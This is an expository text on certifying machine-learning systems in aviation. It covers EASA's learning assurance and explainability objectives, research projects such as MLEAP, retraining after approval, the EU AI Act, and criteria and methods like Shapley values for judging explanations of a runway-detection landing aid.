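Configuration managers can rebuild ordinary software from its stored source code and compiler. A learned model depends on the whole training process, including the data, the software framework and the specialised hardware, according to EASA's report with Daedalean, as quoted in Aviation Today (2021). It also depends on the random seed, a number that usually determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with different seeds produce different networks, even if everything else is the same.

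Recording the random seed may not be enough to reproduce a trained network. Graphics processors split a sum among many small units, which may finish in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can build up over millions of training steps. The team should therefore store the trained weights and decide in advance how similar a rebuilt network must be to the original. The baseline also has to include the conversion tools, because a new version of an exporter could change the target model even if the weights stay the same.

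Process assurance staff have to make sure that the test data stay independent. The team can break this independence by accident. If a program assigns pictures to the three sets at random, consecutive pictures from one approach will end up in both the training and test sets, and the network will do well on the test partly because it has seen nearly identical pictures. Auditors can require the team to keep all the pictures from an approach, or even an airport, in one set. They can also count how many candidate networks the developers tried on the test set, because the statistical margin has to grow with that number.

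Liaison with the authority has to begin before data collection, because data are expensive to replace. Suppose a company films 15,000 approaches in dry weather. It would have to fly again if EASA then asked for wet runways, and relabel everything if EASA rejected the rule for marking corners. In a certification project, EASA can set out its expectations in a Certification Review Item, which is similar to an FAA issue paper. Agreeing early on the domain, the labelling rules and the accuracy measures would avoid most of this risk.

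### MLEAP's trials of data, generalisation and robustness

EASA commissioned MLEAP to find methods applicants could use for the more difficult objectives. Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, carried out the two-year project with LNE, the French national testing laboratory, and Numalis, a software company. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes trials on three applications: speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, and networks that reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

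The first task was to assess whether data are complete (cover all the relevant conditions) and representative (match the mix of conditions in service). The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties, and none of the methods it tried could isolate even some of them, so an expert has to interpret the results. Methods for tables and images gave useful information, but those for speech did not. More fundamentally, Galibert and colleagues note that nobody can measure what is missing from the data without knowing the full range of conditions in the world.

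Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If low sun occurs on 2% of approaches, a representative set of 10,000 pictures contains about 200 with low sun, perhaps too few to learn from. Adding more makes the set less representative. One solution is to add the extra pictures to the training set and keep the real proportion in the test set, but the team still has to justify its choice.

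To assess generalisation, the project calculated theoretical limits on how much worse a network could perform on new data. The limits were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. Galibert and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could pick the worse network. They recommend adding statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out data to put a range around each answer.

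For the third task, EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns ordinary variations in the input, from robustness, which concerns adverse conditions. MLEAP considered empirical methods, such as field trials and expert review of outputs; statistical methods, which calculate scores on large test sets; and formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. The table summarises MLEAP's judgement of what each type of method can show.

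| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, probably too large a problem |
| Stability of the trained or target model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in rare combinations of conditions | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible together with statistics |
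| Relevance: which parts of the input affect the output | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable together with empirical checks |
| Reachability: which states the whole system can get into | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |

Galibert and colleagues say they made this assessment in advance, so it does not summarize the experiments. They conclude from the experiments that applicants can meet EASA's stability and robustness requirements, preferably by combining methods. They would consider purely empirical methods for low-criticality applications.

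Most proofs from formal methods apply only to a small region around one input. Engineers might prove that making a particular picture up to 5% brighter moves the calculated runway position by less than two metres, but the proof would not cover the next picture. Numalis sells a tool for one of the formal methods, so the project's assessment of these methods was not fully neutral.

### Objectives that engineers may be unable to verify

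De Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024) also tried EASA's objectives but were less satisfied. In *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, they applied the objectives to a network that reproduces a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. This should have been an easy case, because developers can calculate as many correct answers as they want. The researchers still found that some definitions were ambiguous, the computation required was prohibitive and the theoretical guarantees were very limited.

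Citing this work, Christensen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the overall process is indisputable, but that engineers can verify some of the objectives only empirically and others not at all. MLEAP's results help in inferring which objectives they mean. The objectives on complete and representative data are the most likely to be unverifiable, because a proof would require full knowledge of the conditions in service. For large networks, engineers can probably verify stability and robustness only empirically, since they can test many inputs and prove properties around some of them but cannot cover the whole domain.

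The objective on generalisation bounds, LM-04, is partly verifiable. Once the network is fixed, developers can calculate a valid bound from fresh test data. Predicting the bound beforehand, from the training data and the design of the network, is much harder, and MLEAP's results on this for deep networks were inconclusive. EASA separates the two tasks in Proposed Issue 03, where, according to Christensen and colleagues' study of safety nets, LM-04 becomes one objective for the advance estimate and another for the later check. The split clarifies what an applicant has to do, but the theory needed for the advance estimate is still missing.

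EASA's ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace provides another partial answer. EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with the intended behaviour for several key objectives. The project relied mainly on theoretical arguments and recommended no specific tools.

The objection hardly applies to some networks, such as a collision avoidance network with a finite table of right answers, because developers can check every entry. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every entry directly satisfies LM-10 and IMP-11, the objectives for testing the trained and target models against their requirements. The magnetic-field network has no such complete table, because an aircraft's position varies continuously.

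Engineers also verify most hand-written programs by testing them, so relying on tests is not a serious defect in itself. Objectives that nobody can fully meet are a bigger problem, because the applicant and the authority then have to agree on a substitute, which may differ from project to project.

### A partly automatic score for level D

Engineers have to produce much of this evidence again for every new version of a model, so there is a good case for automating it. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to automate part of the work at level D. Software checks the data and measures the model's accuracy, including on noisy, blurred or partly hidden objects. People help to judge the integration, the handling of uncertain cases and the usability. The researchers convert the results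 into scores out of 100 and combine them in a weighted average.

They tried the method on Air Sight, an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft.

| Process | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 30% |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 35% |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 20% |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 15% |
| Total | 74.7 | 100% |

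Sridhar and colleagues classify 74.7 as "moderate assurance" and conclude that the system meets the criteria for level D. A regulator might well disagree with their conclusion. Under DO-178C, an applicant must satisfy every applicable objective, but in a weighted average, good test results can make up for poor audits. If the quality assurance score fell to 30, the total would still be 70.2, which also counts as moderate.

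The low scores are in areas that matter a great deal for a learned system: audits and reviews (50), monitoring in service (55) and change management (58). The researchers acknowledge that Air Sight has no structured procedure for updates after certification. Their automatic tests look useful for repeating checks on each new version, but the total score is much less useful because it can hide a missing procedure.

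### Retraining after approval

Sridhar and colleagues would reopen the approval if accuracy fell below the required level, if the data or the model's architecture changed by more than 30%, or if operating conditions or the handling of uncertain outputs changed substantially. Otherwise, they would rely on periodic checks for drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the model's performance. The 30% threshold looks too generous. In the example of the operator whose flights mostly arrive around sunset, the error rate was five times as high, although only 8% of the approaches differed.

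Retraining changes the approved design, but drift does not, because the weights stay the same. When programmers modify ordinary software, they analyse which parts the change affects and retest those. After retraining, any weight may be different, so engineers have to treat the whole network as changed.

European rules divide design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones. An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself, while major changes normally need EASA's approval. An applicant would struggle to argue that a retrained level C network is a minor change without first repeating most of the verification.

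The earlier requirements and operational design domain may still apply, and engineers can run the new network on recorded pictures from earlier approaches, which takes far less time than flying them again. Reusing recordings works for the landing aid if it only displays a position and the pilot did not follow it during the recorded flights. If the aid had steered the aircraft, a different network would have produced a different flight path, and the camera would have recorded different pictures. The team can't use a recording as test data if it has added the same pictures to the training set or used the network's errors on them to decide what to change.

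*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for systems in service is vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. Christensen and colleagues propose extending the W-shaped process with a loop that uses data from service to produce improved versions. They leave open how much data the aircraft should send back, how to transfer it securely, and what to do if a new model needs new hardware. For systems with high assurance levels, they recommend going through the loop several times before applying for certification, so that much of the retraining happens before approval and doesn't require reopening it.

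## Why is explainability required during development?

Test results, data records and stored versions show how well a network performs and how engineers produced it, but not what the network responds to in an image. One network might find a runway by its painted edges and another by the lights in front of it, and both could get the same test score.

EASA therefore asks for explainability as well. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02 of its concept paper) defines this as providing "understandable, reliable, and relevant" information on how an application produces its results, at a time and level of detail that suit the recipient. A diagram of the network's layers may help the engineer who built it but would only distract a pilot on approach.

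### Development and operational explainability

EASA divides explainability by audience. Development explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to understand in detail how the system works internally. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to understand an output well enough to act on it. Maintenance engineers can belong to either group, depending on whether they maintain the system or use it to maintain something else.

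EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, the 2021 version of the concept paper, covered development and operational explainability in one chapter, separate from learning assurance. In Issue 02, EASA moved development explainability into AI assurance, beside learning assurance and data recording, and made operational explainability the first topic under human factors. EASA now also expects the amount of development explainability to depend mainly on how critical the system is, while the need for operational explainability depends on the AI level.

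Explainability is integral in the sense that it supports work throughout the system's life, although the standards do not list it as an integral process. Explanations can help developers find faults, help assessors judge the model and help investigators after an accident. However, EASA considers explanations impractical until learning assurance has given confidence in the model's performance.

The industry standard, ED-324, may have no matching requirement. Its committee named explainability among its concerns in 2021, but none of the processes that Bezzecchi and colleagues list for the draft is about explainability. Another process, such as model design, could still include an explainability objective. The first issue leaves out human factors, and with them operational explainability. An applicant who follows ED-324 will therefore probably need other ways to meet many of EASA's explainability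 objectives.

### What explanations add to test results

One argument for requiring explainability is that explanations partly replace lost traceability. EASA accepts in its 2026 conference paper that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. An explanation instead links an output to the parts of the input that produced it. If the landing aid's network has to find the four corners of a runway and responds mainly to the areas around them, a reviewer has some reason to think it works as intended.

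Explanations are a weak replacement for traceability, because engineers can trace every line of a program, while an explanation often covers only one image. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 uses the operational domain and the operational design domain as the "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can then at least check that an output occurred within the declared conditions. Cima and colleagues were also cautious when they began studying explanation methods in 2020, setting out to identify which gaps in learning assurance these methods could fill, "if any".

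A better argument is that an explanation can reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason. Suppose the approach lights are on in 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures. One network relies on the runway's edges and fails on 100 pictures where the paint is faint. Another relies on the lights and fails on the 100 pictures without them. Both are right on 99% of the test pictures. At an airport where the lights are off on one approach in five, the second network would be wrong on about 20% of approaches.

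The testers could have found this by comparing results with the lights on and off, but only if they had thought of the lights. An explanation that highlights the lights gives them a reason to check them. They can then collect 1,000 pictures without lights and measure the effect. The explanation only has to suggest what to test, because the proof comes from the new test.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, made of readable rules, contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthma patients. The project's neural network was more accurate, but the researchers rejected it for use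 on patients because they couldn't see what similar patterns it had learned.

Explanations also help with the safety assessment, in which engineers have to predict how a function will fail. A list of past errors covers only conditions that were in the data. If engineers know that the network relies on two long parallel lines, they can predict that it might mistake a taxiway or a straight road for a runway, even if no test picture contains one. They can also check whether the monitor would make the same mistake. Such explanations suggest which failures to analyse, but they don't show how often those failures will occur.

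All these uses assume that the explanation reflects what the network computes. A suspicious explanation is a good reason to investigate, but reassuring explanations for a few hundred pictures are poor evidence that the network has no hidden fault.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

If a developer examines a model's outputs early and finds a problem, they can still collect more pictures. An engineer can use some explanation methods without preparation, such as calculating which pixels affected an output, even years after training has ended. But a problem found after certification may mean reopening the approval.

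Other parts of explainability depend on decisions engineers make early, such as the choice of architecture. A network that outputs only a distance to the runway gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. If it outputs the positions of the runway's corners in the image, and ordinary software uses them to calculate the distance, an engineer can draw the corners on the image and see immediately whether the network found the runway. Changing the output later would mean training a new network.

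Labels also limit what a system can explain. If the system should tell the crew that the aid is unreliable because the runway markings are worn, the developers may need training pictures in which people have labelled worn markings. Labelling the pictures from 15,000 approaches this way would be slow and expensive. Monitors need processing power, and perhaps separate hardware if the applicant wants to count them as independent. A recorder needs memory and a data connection that can carry the camera pictures.

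The case for working on explainability during development is therefore strongest for the system's structure, monitors and recorders, and weakest for methods that engineers can apply to any finished network.

### Stakeholders and methods

Issue 02 has 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine concern development and the period after operation. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of them needs. EASA suggests these needs include at least a stronger link between inputs and outputs, detection of remaining bias and the absence of unintended behaviour.

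For the landing aid, the result might look like this.

| Stakeholder | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did the network place this runway 60 metres too close? | The parts of the picture that affected the answer |
| Certification specialist | Does the network respond to runways, or to something usually found near them? | Patterns that activate the network across many pictures |
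| Maintenance engineer | Did the fault come from the camera or the network? | Monitor readings from before the fault |
| Accident investigator | What did the aid show on this approach, and why? | Recorded inputs and outputs, and the exact version of the network |

Under EXP-03, the applicant should then identify and document methods that meet these needs. Item-level methods explain the model as a whole. For example, an engineer can search for the images that make a particular neuron respond most strongly. Output-level methods explain a single result. A saliency map marks the pixels that most influenced the result, and a local approximation replaces the network with a much simpler formula that is valid only for inputs very similar to the one that produced it.

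EASA took its list of methods from CoDANN II and calls it illustrative, because the methods mainly suit networks that process images. EASA expects better practice to emerge from research. As written, EXP-03 doesn't set a standard that a method must meet, so an applicant could document a saliency map carefully without showing that the map is correct.

### Confidence figures and monitors

The next five objectives have little to do with explanations in the everyday sense. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate the level of confidence in its outputs, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. These confidence levels are useful only if they are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the outputs marked as 90% certain are correct.

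Designers can use a confidence figure to withhold doubtful outputs, but this also withholds some good ones. Suppose the landing aid is wrong on 100 of 10,000 pictures, and a confidence limit removes 80% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. The share of wrong answers among those that remain falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but the system withholds 377 answers, 297 of them correct. A stricter limit would remove more errors but interrupt the guidance more often.

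The confidence score often comes from the same network and image as the answer, so both can be wrong at once. An applicant would find it hard to present the score as an independent monitor.

EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether both the range and the distribution of its inputs are within the operational design domain. The aircraft can check the range on every approach, for example by calculating the sun's height from the time and position. It can do this only for conditions it can measure, which is a reason to define the domain in measurable terms. For example, a "dry runway" limit is of little use if the monitor can't detect water.

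Nobody can tell from a single approach whether operating conditions match the distribution in the test data. If low sun affected 2% of the approaches in the test data, an operator should expect about two in its first 100. If it records ten, the mix of conditions has almost certainly changed, since the probability of seeing that many by chance is below one in 10,000. Each of those approaches may have been within the permitted range, so a warning to the pilot would have been wrong, but the developers need to know because the error rate they measured no longer applies to that operator.

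A network may be unable to handle an input even when the input is within its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a detector of European road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the detector to learn it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A monitor that checks only whether the car is in Europe would catch the first problem and miss the other two.

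Detecting the other two requires comparing the new input with what the model has learned, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Hodge and colleagues also list faults outside the model that can make its inputs unfamiliar, such as a blurred camera or a program that uses Celsius in a system that expects Fahrenheit. Engineers could meet a narrow reading of EXP-05 without addressing any of these cases, but they would miss many of the inputs that matter.

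EXP-06 adds a check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits. The landing aid can't measure its true error in flight without a second source of position, but it can reject impossible results. At 60 metres per second, the aircraft moves 6 metres between pictures taken a tenth of a second apart. If the calculated distance to the runway changes by 50 metres between those pictures, at least one of the two distances is wrong. This check would not detect a constant error of 50 metres, because the change from one picture to the next would still be correct.

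The system monitors whether confidence stays above the specified level (EXP-07), and the results of all three monitors go into the recorded data (EXP-08).

### Recording what happened

EXP-09 calls for a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight, including how it interacted with its user. EASA distinguishes three purposes.

| Purpose | Who does the work | Example | Crash-protected recorder |
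|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of daily operations | The operator | Checking how crews use the system | Not needed |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Detecting a drift in the inputs | Not needed |
| Accident or incident investigation | Official investigators | Reconstructing the sequence of events | Needed for airborne systems |

Recording should start automatically by the time the system begins to operate and continue until it stops. For the first two purposes, the data should show the nature, time and size of each departure from expected behaviour, and let analysts follow trends over long periods. After an accident, investigators should also be able to tell when communication between the crew and the system broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of what the crew did. The memory has to survive a crash and keep its contents without power, and investigators need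 tools that can read it even if it is damaged.

The argument for recording is the strongest in the group. Because the network is fixed, investigators who have the original picture and the exact version of the network can run it again, change the picture slightly and see what affects the result. They can also use explanation methods invented after the accident, but no method will help them without the original picture.

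If each picture contains 500,000 one-byte values, recording ten pictures a second takes 300 MB for a one-minute approach. Compression would reduce this, but most video compression changes the pixels slightly, and a network close to a wrong answer might then give a different result. The applicant could instead record each picture after the cropping software has reduced it, but investigators could not then check the cropping. EASA asks for an accurate reconstruction of the inputs and outputs but does not specify these details, so an applicant should agree on them before choosing the recorder.

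### What end users need to know

The remaining ten objectives concern the end user. EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient for Level 1A systems, which only help a person perceive a situation. Its examples include an improved display of nearby traffic. The landing aid seems comparable, so it may need no special explanations for the pilot, although its developers still have to meet the development objectives. Level 3B systems have no end user to inform.

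Explanations matter more from Level 1B upwards, where the system helps a person choose. EASA mentions an assistant that suggests where to divert. Suppose it recommends an airport 80 kilometres away when another is 50 kilometres away. Under EXP-10, the applicant works out whether this output needs an explanation, and under EXP-11, the system must present any explanation clearly and unambiguously.

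EXP-12 requires the explanation to help the crew judge whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests it could include the goal, the factors the system considered and their weights, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. An explanation such as "Nearer runway too short when wet; rain reported at 14:10" would be enough for many crews. If one pilot knows the rain has stopped, the crew can see why the advice might now be wrong.

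The amount of detail in an explanation (EXP-13) depends on the user's expertise, the situation and how much the user trusts the system. Where the system allows it, users should be able to adjust the detail (EXP-14). A long explanation may distract the crew from flying, while a very short one may not tell them enough to judge the advice.

EASA observes that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail, while a doubtful user may want more. But its 2026 paper also warns that operators may trust outputs too much as well as too little, so designers should be careful about giving trusting users less detail. A pilot who trusts the assistant too much has the greatest need to see that its weather report is an hour old. EASA lists building trust among the purposes of operational explainability, but recognises that some explanations, such as a malfunction warning, should not increase trust.

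EXP-15 covers the timing of explanations. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, the crew should know beforehand, because the extra drag affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, it may be better to give the explanation afterwards. EXP-16 lets the user ask for an explanation or more detail when needed. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as "latent" explainability, since they can use it to work out for themselves why the system acted as it did.

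EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. The value of every other explanation objective depends on this one, but EASA suggests no means of complying with it.

The last two objectives cover the monitors' warnings to the user. Training must include procedures for these warnings (EXP-18), and the system must alert the user to unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19). If the landing aid reports low confidence at 200 feet, the pilot should already know whether to continue by eye or abandon the approach.

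### The AI Act and the next rules

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limits and, where relevant, the information it can give to explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

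Both articles are mainly about people who use the system, so they support operational explainability more directly than development explainability. The closest provisions for development are Article 11, on technical documentation, and Article 12, on automatic logs. None of the four articles requires a particular method, such as saliency maps, so EASA's EXP-02 and EXP-03 go further than the Act.

These articles also do not apply directly to aircraft systems. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. This wording lets the rule-makers adapt the requirements to aviation. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking task, cites both the high-risk requirements and Article 108 as the reasons for the work.

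An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the general dates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For aircraft equipment, the date the aviation rules take effect matters more, because applicants will have to comply with those rules.

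NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards official specifications. Its full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Halldale lists explainability as one of the framework's main elements, along with technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. The proposal would therefore move explainability from an informal concept paper into those specifications.

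The scope of explainability is still changing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, in its slides on the ethics objectives, shows EASA moving material on interaction with AI to the explainability objectives and material on overreliance to human factors.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 keeps the division between development and operational explainability, and the four-part framework now has a block called human-centred design. For Level 3 systems, EASA adds remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the human overseer. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14. With delegated oversight, the confidence figures and monitor results would presumably go to the independent system, which does not need an explanation in words.

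### Is evidence of performance enough?

The FAA's six characteristics of a trained model do not include explainability. Bezzecchi and colleagues also list no explanation methods among the contents of Collins Aerospace's white paper on its cruise-level network. This suggests that an applicant can get a network at a low assurance level accepted on other evidence.

The FAA and EASA disagree less than they appear to. The FAA's list includes the level of confidence in an output and the model's behaviour outside its operational design domain, which overlap with EXP-04 and EXP-05. The FAA's roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise this principle as meaning that applicants will have to show that the system's decisions trace back to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. The word "or" allows for a system that people can supervise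 without understanding how it works.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that demanding explanations from AI could deprive patients of more accurate systems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they use lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on such treatments because trials show that the treatments help, and London argues that AI should be held to the same standard. Theories of why a treatment works have often been wrong, so a convincing explanation may be weaker evidence than a good trial.

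This is a serious objection to any rule that accepts explanations in place of tests. EASA's guidance does not accept them as a substitute, because it puts learning assurance first. The objection is also weaker where testing can't show that a system meets its target, as with hazardous failure conditions. Explanations can't measure whether the system meets that target either, but they can direct limited testing towards the conditions most likely to cause problems.

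London's argument also depends on the trial resembling later use. The asthma rule would have scored well on records from the same hospitals but harmed patients as soon as doctors used it to change treatment. The argument is about explanations of how a model works, so it is not a reason to omit monitors or recorders. Medicine has an equivalent of these in the reporting of side effects after a drug is approved.

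Rudin (2019) objects from the opposite side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation that matched a complicated model on every input would be as complicated as the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong for some inputs. Rudin therefore wants models that people can read directly, and rejects the common belief that these have to be less accurate. Her example is a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences that predicted re-arrest about as well as a widely used commercial score.

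Rudin's argument is strong where the inputs are few and have a clear meaning, as in that example. It is harder to apply to the landing aid, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself and no short list of rules is enough to identify a runway in all lighting conditions. She points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data, but these still rely on learned features that are difficult to interpret.

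Engineers can follow part of her advice by giving the network a smaller task. If the network finds only the corners, they can read and verify the geometry that turns corners into guidance, and only the corner-finding remains opaque. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention more interpretable architectures as one way to meet EASA's requirement.

EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some objectives, and that the W-shaped process may not make a complex neural network transparent enough. Its framework includes an extra layer of protection, such as the satellite-based monitor, to address the remaining risk. For a function with only a few meaningful inputs, EASA could reasonably go further and ask the applicant to show why a readable model would not suffice.

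## What must an explanation show to count as evidence?

Suppose an applicant shows a certification specialist a heat map suggesting that the landing aid's network responds most strongly to the runway. The network may have found the runway for the right reason, or the mapping method may highlight sharp lines in every picture, whatever the network does with them. Cima and colleagues cite research showing that some explanation methods describe the data instead of the model. The specialist needs a way to tell which of the two this heat map describes.

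### Needs without a pass mark

The applicant specifies the explainability needs under EXP-02, then documents methods "satisfying the specified AI explainability needs" under EXP-03, and so largely decides what counts as a pass. Almost any heat map would satisfy a need such as "understand how the network finds the runway". A need such as "identify the part of the image that most affects where the network places the runway corner" is harder to satisfy, because an engineer can cover that part and see how far the calculated corner moves.

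EASA accepts that explainability "has to be operationalised" before anyone can assess it. For end users, it proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The list gives applicants and assessors something to discuss but contains no scores.

The assurance level affects which objectives apply and who checks the work, but it doesn't set a threshold that an explanation must meet. No entry in EASA's table of objectives requires an explanation method to pass a stricter test at a higher level. EASA could still set such a test for a single project in a Certification Review Item.

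### Six criteria

An assessor and an applicant could use six criteria to set a pass mark. The measurements below are suggestions for the landing aid and do not come from a standard.

| Criterion | Definition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation reflects what the network computes | Cover the areas marked as important, then equally large unmarked areas, and compare how far the calculated corners move |
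| Stability | A small change to the picture that leaves the output alone also leaves the explanation alone | Brighten the picture by 2% and measure how much the old and new marked areas overlap |
| Coverage | The explanations span the operational design domain | Draw pictures at random from each condition in the domain and report which conditions have enough |
| Link to a requirement | The explanation could support or contradict a stated requirement | Write down beforehand which result would count against the requirement |
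| Comprehension | The intended readers draw correct conclusions | Ask specialists to predict the network's output on new pictures, with and without the explanation |
| Power to reveal a defect | Explanations of faulty networks look different from those of sound ones | Plant faults in some networks and count how many the reviewers find |

The last measurement needs two numbers. If reviewers find the fault in eight of ten faulty networks, their sensitivity is 80%. If they also clear nine of ten sound networks, their specificity is 90%. Neither number is enough alone, because reviewers who rejected every network would have 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity.

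Some other measurements are easy to misread. Covering part of a runway with a grey square produces an image no camera would take, and the network may react to the square instead of the missing pavement. Engineers can reduce this problem by filling the covered area in several different ways. High stability can also be meaningless, because an explanation method that drew the same outline on every image would be perfectly stable.

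Coverage depends on how the examples are chosen. Cima and colleagues warn that papers on one popular method usually present images carefully selected as the "most interpretable". An applicant can avoid this by fixing a random selection rule before producing any explanations. If low sun affects 2% of approaches, a random sample of 150 approaches has a 95% chance of including at least one with low sun.

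Faithfulness has to come first. Readers who fully understand an unfaithful explanation will be confident in a wrong belief about the model, and meeting the other criteria will not correct their mistake.

### One picture, four explanations

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that a runway photographed from several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

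In this invented case, the network places all four corners correctly, but it relies on the approach lights. One corner moves by six pixels when engineers cover the lights, but by half a pixel when they cover the runway's edges.

| Explanation | Meets | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map that outlines the runway's edges | Comprehension, stability | Faithfulness, because the edges hardly affect the result |
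| Heat map that marks the approach lights | Faithfulness, power to reveal the defect | Coverage, because it concerns one picture |
| Heat map made by sliding a 20-pixel grey square over the picture | Comprehension | Power to reveal the defect, because the square covers lights and edges together |
| Complete list of the network's weights | Faithfulness | Comprehension |

The first map is the most dangerous because it shows what the reviewer hopes to see. The second covers only one picture, but it is useful because it gives engineers a reason to test the aid with the lights off.

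### Shapley values

Several popular methods give each input feature a number, called an attribution, for its share in the output. The best-known rule for dividing the output comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among cooperating players. For a network, the features are the players and the output is the winnings.

Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in the set *S* keep their present values and the others take values from a collection of reference pictures. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

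φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. If we reveal the features one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value is the average change in the output when feature *i* appears.

A simple classifier might use three yes-or-no features: runway edges, threshold markings and approach lights. It reports a runway (1) if it detects the edges and at least one of the other two, and otherwise outputs 0. The picture being explained has all three features, and the reference picture has none. The features can be added to the reference picture one at a time in six orders. The output changes from 0 to 1 when the edges are added in four of these orders, when the markings are added in one, and when the lights are added in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the edges, 1/6 for the markings and 1/6 for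 the lights.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the present output and the average reference output. Features that play identical roles get equal values, and a feature that never affects the output gets zero. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum of its values in those two models. Shapley proved that no other rule for assigning values has all four properties.

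The properties don't guarantee that the values are relevant to the reviewer's question, and the choice of reference pictures can hide a defect. Suppose a faulty classifier reports a runway only if it detects both edges and lights. If the lights are on in 99% of the reference pictures, their Shapley value in a normal picture is at most 0.01, because learning that they are on barely changes the classifier's expected output. Yet the classifier misses every runway whose lights are off. An assessor should therefore treat the reference pictures as part of the evidence.

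An exact calculation of Shapley values has to include every set of features. Three features have eight sets, but 30 have about a billion. SHAP, the most common software for calculating these values, therefore samples the sets or blocks out groups of pixels, which adds error.

### Explanations that fix the output

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that, at their present values, fix the output whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that if any feature were removed from the set, the remaining ones would no longer guarantee the output.

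An engineer can find such an explanation by freeing the features in turn. In the original three-feature classifier, freeing the lights doesn't change the output, because edges and markings are enough for the classifier to output "runway". If the engineer also frees the markings, the lights and markings could both be absent and the output could change, so the markings must stay fixed. Freeing the edges instead could also change the output, so the explanation is edges and markings.

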